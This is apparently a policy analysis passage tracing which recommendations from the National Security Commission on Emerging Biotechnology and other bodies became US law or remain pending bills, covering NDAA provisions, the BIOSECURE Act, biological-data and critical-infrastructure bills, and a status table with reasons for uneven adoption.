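According to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act also included measures based on proposals the commission made in May 2024, before its final report.

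The commission deserves less credit for the BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed as part of the fiscal 2026 defence act. It restricts federal agencies from contracting with "biotechnology companies of concern", and companies that depend on them could lose federal money. This fits the commission's worry about Chinese suppliers, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that lawmakers first introduced the measure in the 2023–2024 session and nearly passed it in the previous year's defence act.

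NSCEB's *Year in Review & Year Ahead* (2026) counts 21 provisions signed into law by January 1, 2026, and a July newsletter from NSCEB (2026) counts 26 by June 1. Because one recommendation can lead to several provisions, and the commission also counts provisions that only partly reflect a recommendation, the higher figure does not mean that Congress had adopted 26 of the commission's 49 recommendations. Both counts credit the White House with acting on nine recommendations.

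### Bills that have not become law

Most of the commission's larger civilian proposals exist only as bills:

- **National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756).** This would create an office to coordinate federal work on biotechnology, including research, regulation and national security.
- **S. 4069.** This would direct NIST to define what makes a biological dataset ready for AI and to develop standards for it.
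- **Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770).** Introduced on June 11, 2026, it would build the commission's single point of entry to biological data.
- **America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832 and S. 4023).** The Interior Department would have 180 days to begin sequencing organisms on public land.
- **Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502).** The Department of Homeland Security would have 45 days to produce and carry out a plan for protecting the industry.
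- **Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522).** The federal cybersecurity agency would help protect systems that hold genomic sequences and "other sensitive biometric data".

The commission announced the last two bills on September 24, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Both are meant to protect biotechnology from malicious actors. The word "biometric" suggests that the data bill is mainly about people's genetic information, the commission's chief concern, rather than data on what makes viruses dangerous. As the National Law Review summarises them, neither bill would stop a developer from training a model on hazardous data that anyone can download.

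Two other bills, neither of which has become law, deal more directly with misuse. The Congressional Research Service reports that S. 3952 addresses the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats, and that S. 4363 would have the next biodefence threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology.

Some of these proposals could still pass as part of the defence act for fiscal 2027. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments that House members submitted, which may not be included in the bill. They include the coordination office, the public-lands project and early versions of both infrastructure bills. None of the 13 corresponds to recommendation 4.4a, the basis for the commission's proposed biosafety and biosecurity body, but the separate screening bill, S. 3741, would carry out part of that idea.

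The House passed its version of the defence act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee sent its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full chamber on June 15, but Democrats objected to the level of military spending and the conflict with Iran, and it did not pass. Staff still began reconciling the two versions in September. The law firm Holland & Knight, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), considered a final act likely but did not expect a vote before December. Congress was still negotiating on November 28 (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*).

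The fate of section 1654 therefore depends partly on disputes unrelated to biosecurity. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists no equivalent among the House committee's main biotechnology provisions, so negotiators would probably have to take section 1654 from the Senate's version. The House list includes a military pilot programme for cloud labs, a smaller version of the commission's proposed network.

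### Where each recommendation stands

In this table, "adopted" and "partly adopted" describe measures in force, and "proposed" describes bills. "Dropped" means the government ended an existing measure. "Not taken up" means no public measure clearly addresses the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Body | Closest measure | Date | Status | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then strategy for data and biological tools | National Academies | Section 1654 of the Senate defence bill | June 2026 | Proposed, in part | Weak: similar aim, no known citation |
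| Tests of AI models before release | Johns Hopkins | Testing rule in Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Dropped | None: the order came first |
| Federal tests of the most capable biological tools | CSIS | CAISI's general testing role | July 2025 | Not taken up | None: the role came first |
| Simpler oversight of risky research | NSCEB | Single review body in the July policy | July 2026 | Partly adopted | Weak: the gain-of-function dispute explains it better |
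| AI-ready biological data | NSCEB | Section 245, for Defense Department data | December 2025 | Partly adopted | Strong |
| The same, across the government | NSCEB | S. 4069 | 2026 | Proposed | Strong |
| Biotechnology in war games | NSCEB | Defense Department biotechnology strategy | December 2025 | Partly adopted | Fairly strong |
| Less reliance on Chinese suppliers | NSCEB | BIOSECURE Act | December 2025 | Adopted for federal contracts and grants | Weak: earlier bill |
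| National coordination office | NSCEB | National Biotechnology Initiative Act | 2025 | Proposed | Strong |
| Single entry point to biological data | NSCEB | Web of Biological Data Act | June 2026 | Proposed | Strong |
| Protection of facilities and genetic data | NSCEB | Two critical infrastructure bills | September 2026 | Proposed | Strong |
| Limits on access to the riskiest pathogen data | Johns Hopkins | Access controls in section 245 | December 2025 | Not taken up | None known |

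### Why some proposals moved and others stalled

Section 245 and S. 4069 apply much the same idea on different scales. Both rely on an existing agency and suit a government that wants to compete with China. Section 245 became law a little over eight months after the commission's report, while S. 4069 is still a bill. The main differences are that section 245 affects only one department's data and was part of a law that Congress passes every year, whereas S. 4069 has to pass on its own or be added to a larger bill.

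Cost probably matters too. Section 245 mostly changes how the Defense Department stores data it already pays for, while the commission's plans for wider standards work at NIST, a data network and a sequencing project would need new money.

Industry support helps a proposal but does not guarantee its adoption. According to NSCEB, America's Living Library Act has 26 endorsements, including from Eli Lilly, Ginkgo Bioworks and Twist Bioscience, and 11 Senate sponsors from both parties. The bill fits competition policy as well as any of the proposals, but it has not passed.

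Cost is a weaker explanation for why the if-then strategy was not adopted, since choosing thresholds is much cheaper than building laboratories and an existing agency could do the work. But no company would gain much from the strategy, and the committee that proposed it had no members in Congress who could write it into a bill, while the commission had four. A warning system also offers officials little immediate reward, because its main output is an instruction to investigate something that may never happen.

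Trump could order the research policy without waiting for Congress, and its supporters cared about gain-of-function research whether or not AI was involved. But the policy relied on federal funding, which limited its reach. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would take a new law.

The remaining bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They may have to do so without the commission's staff, since the commission described 2026 as its final year.
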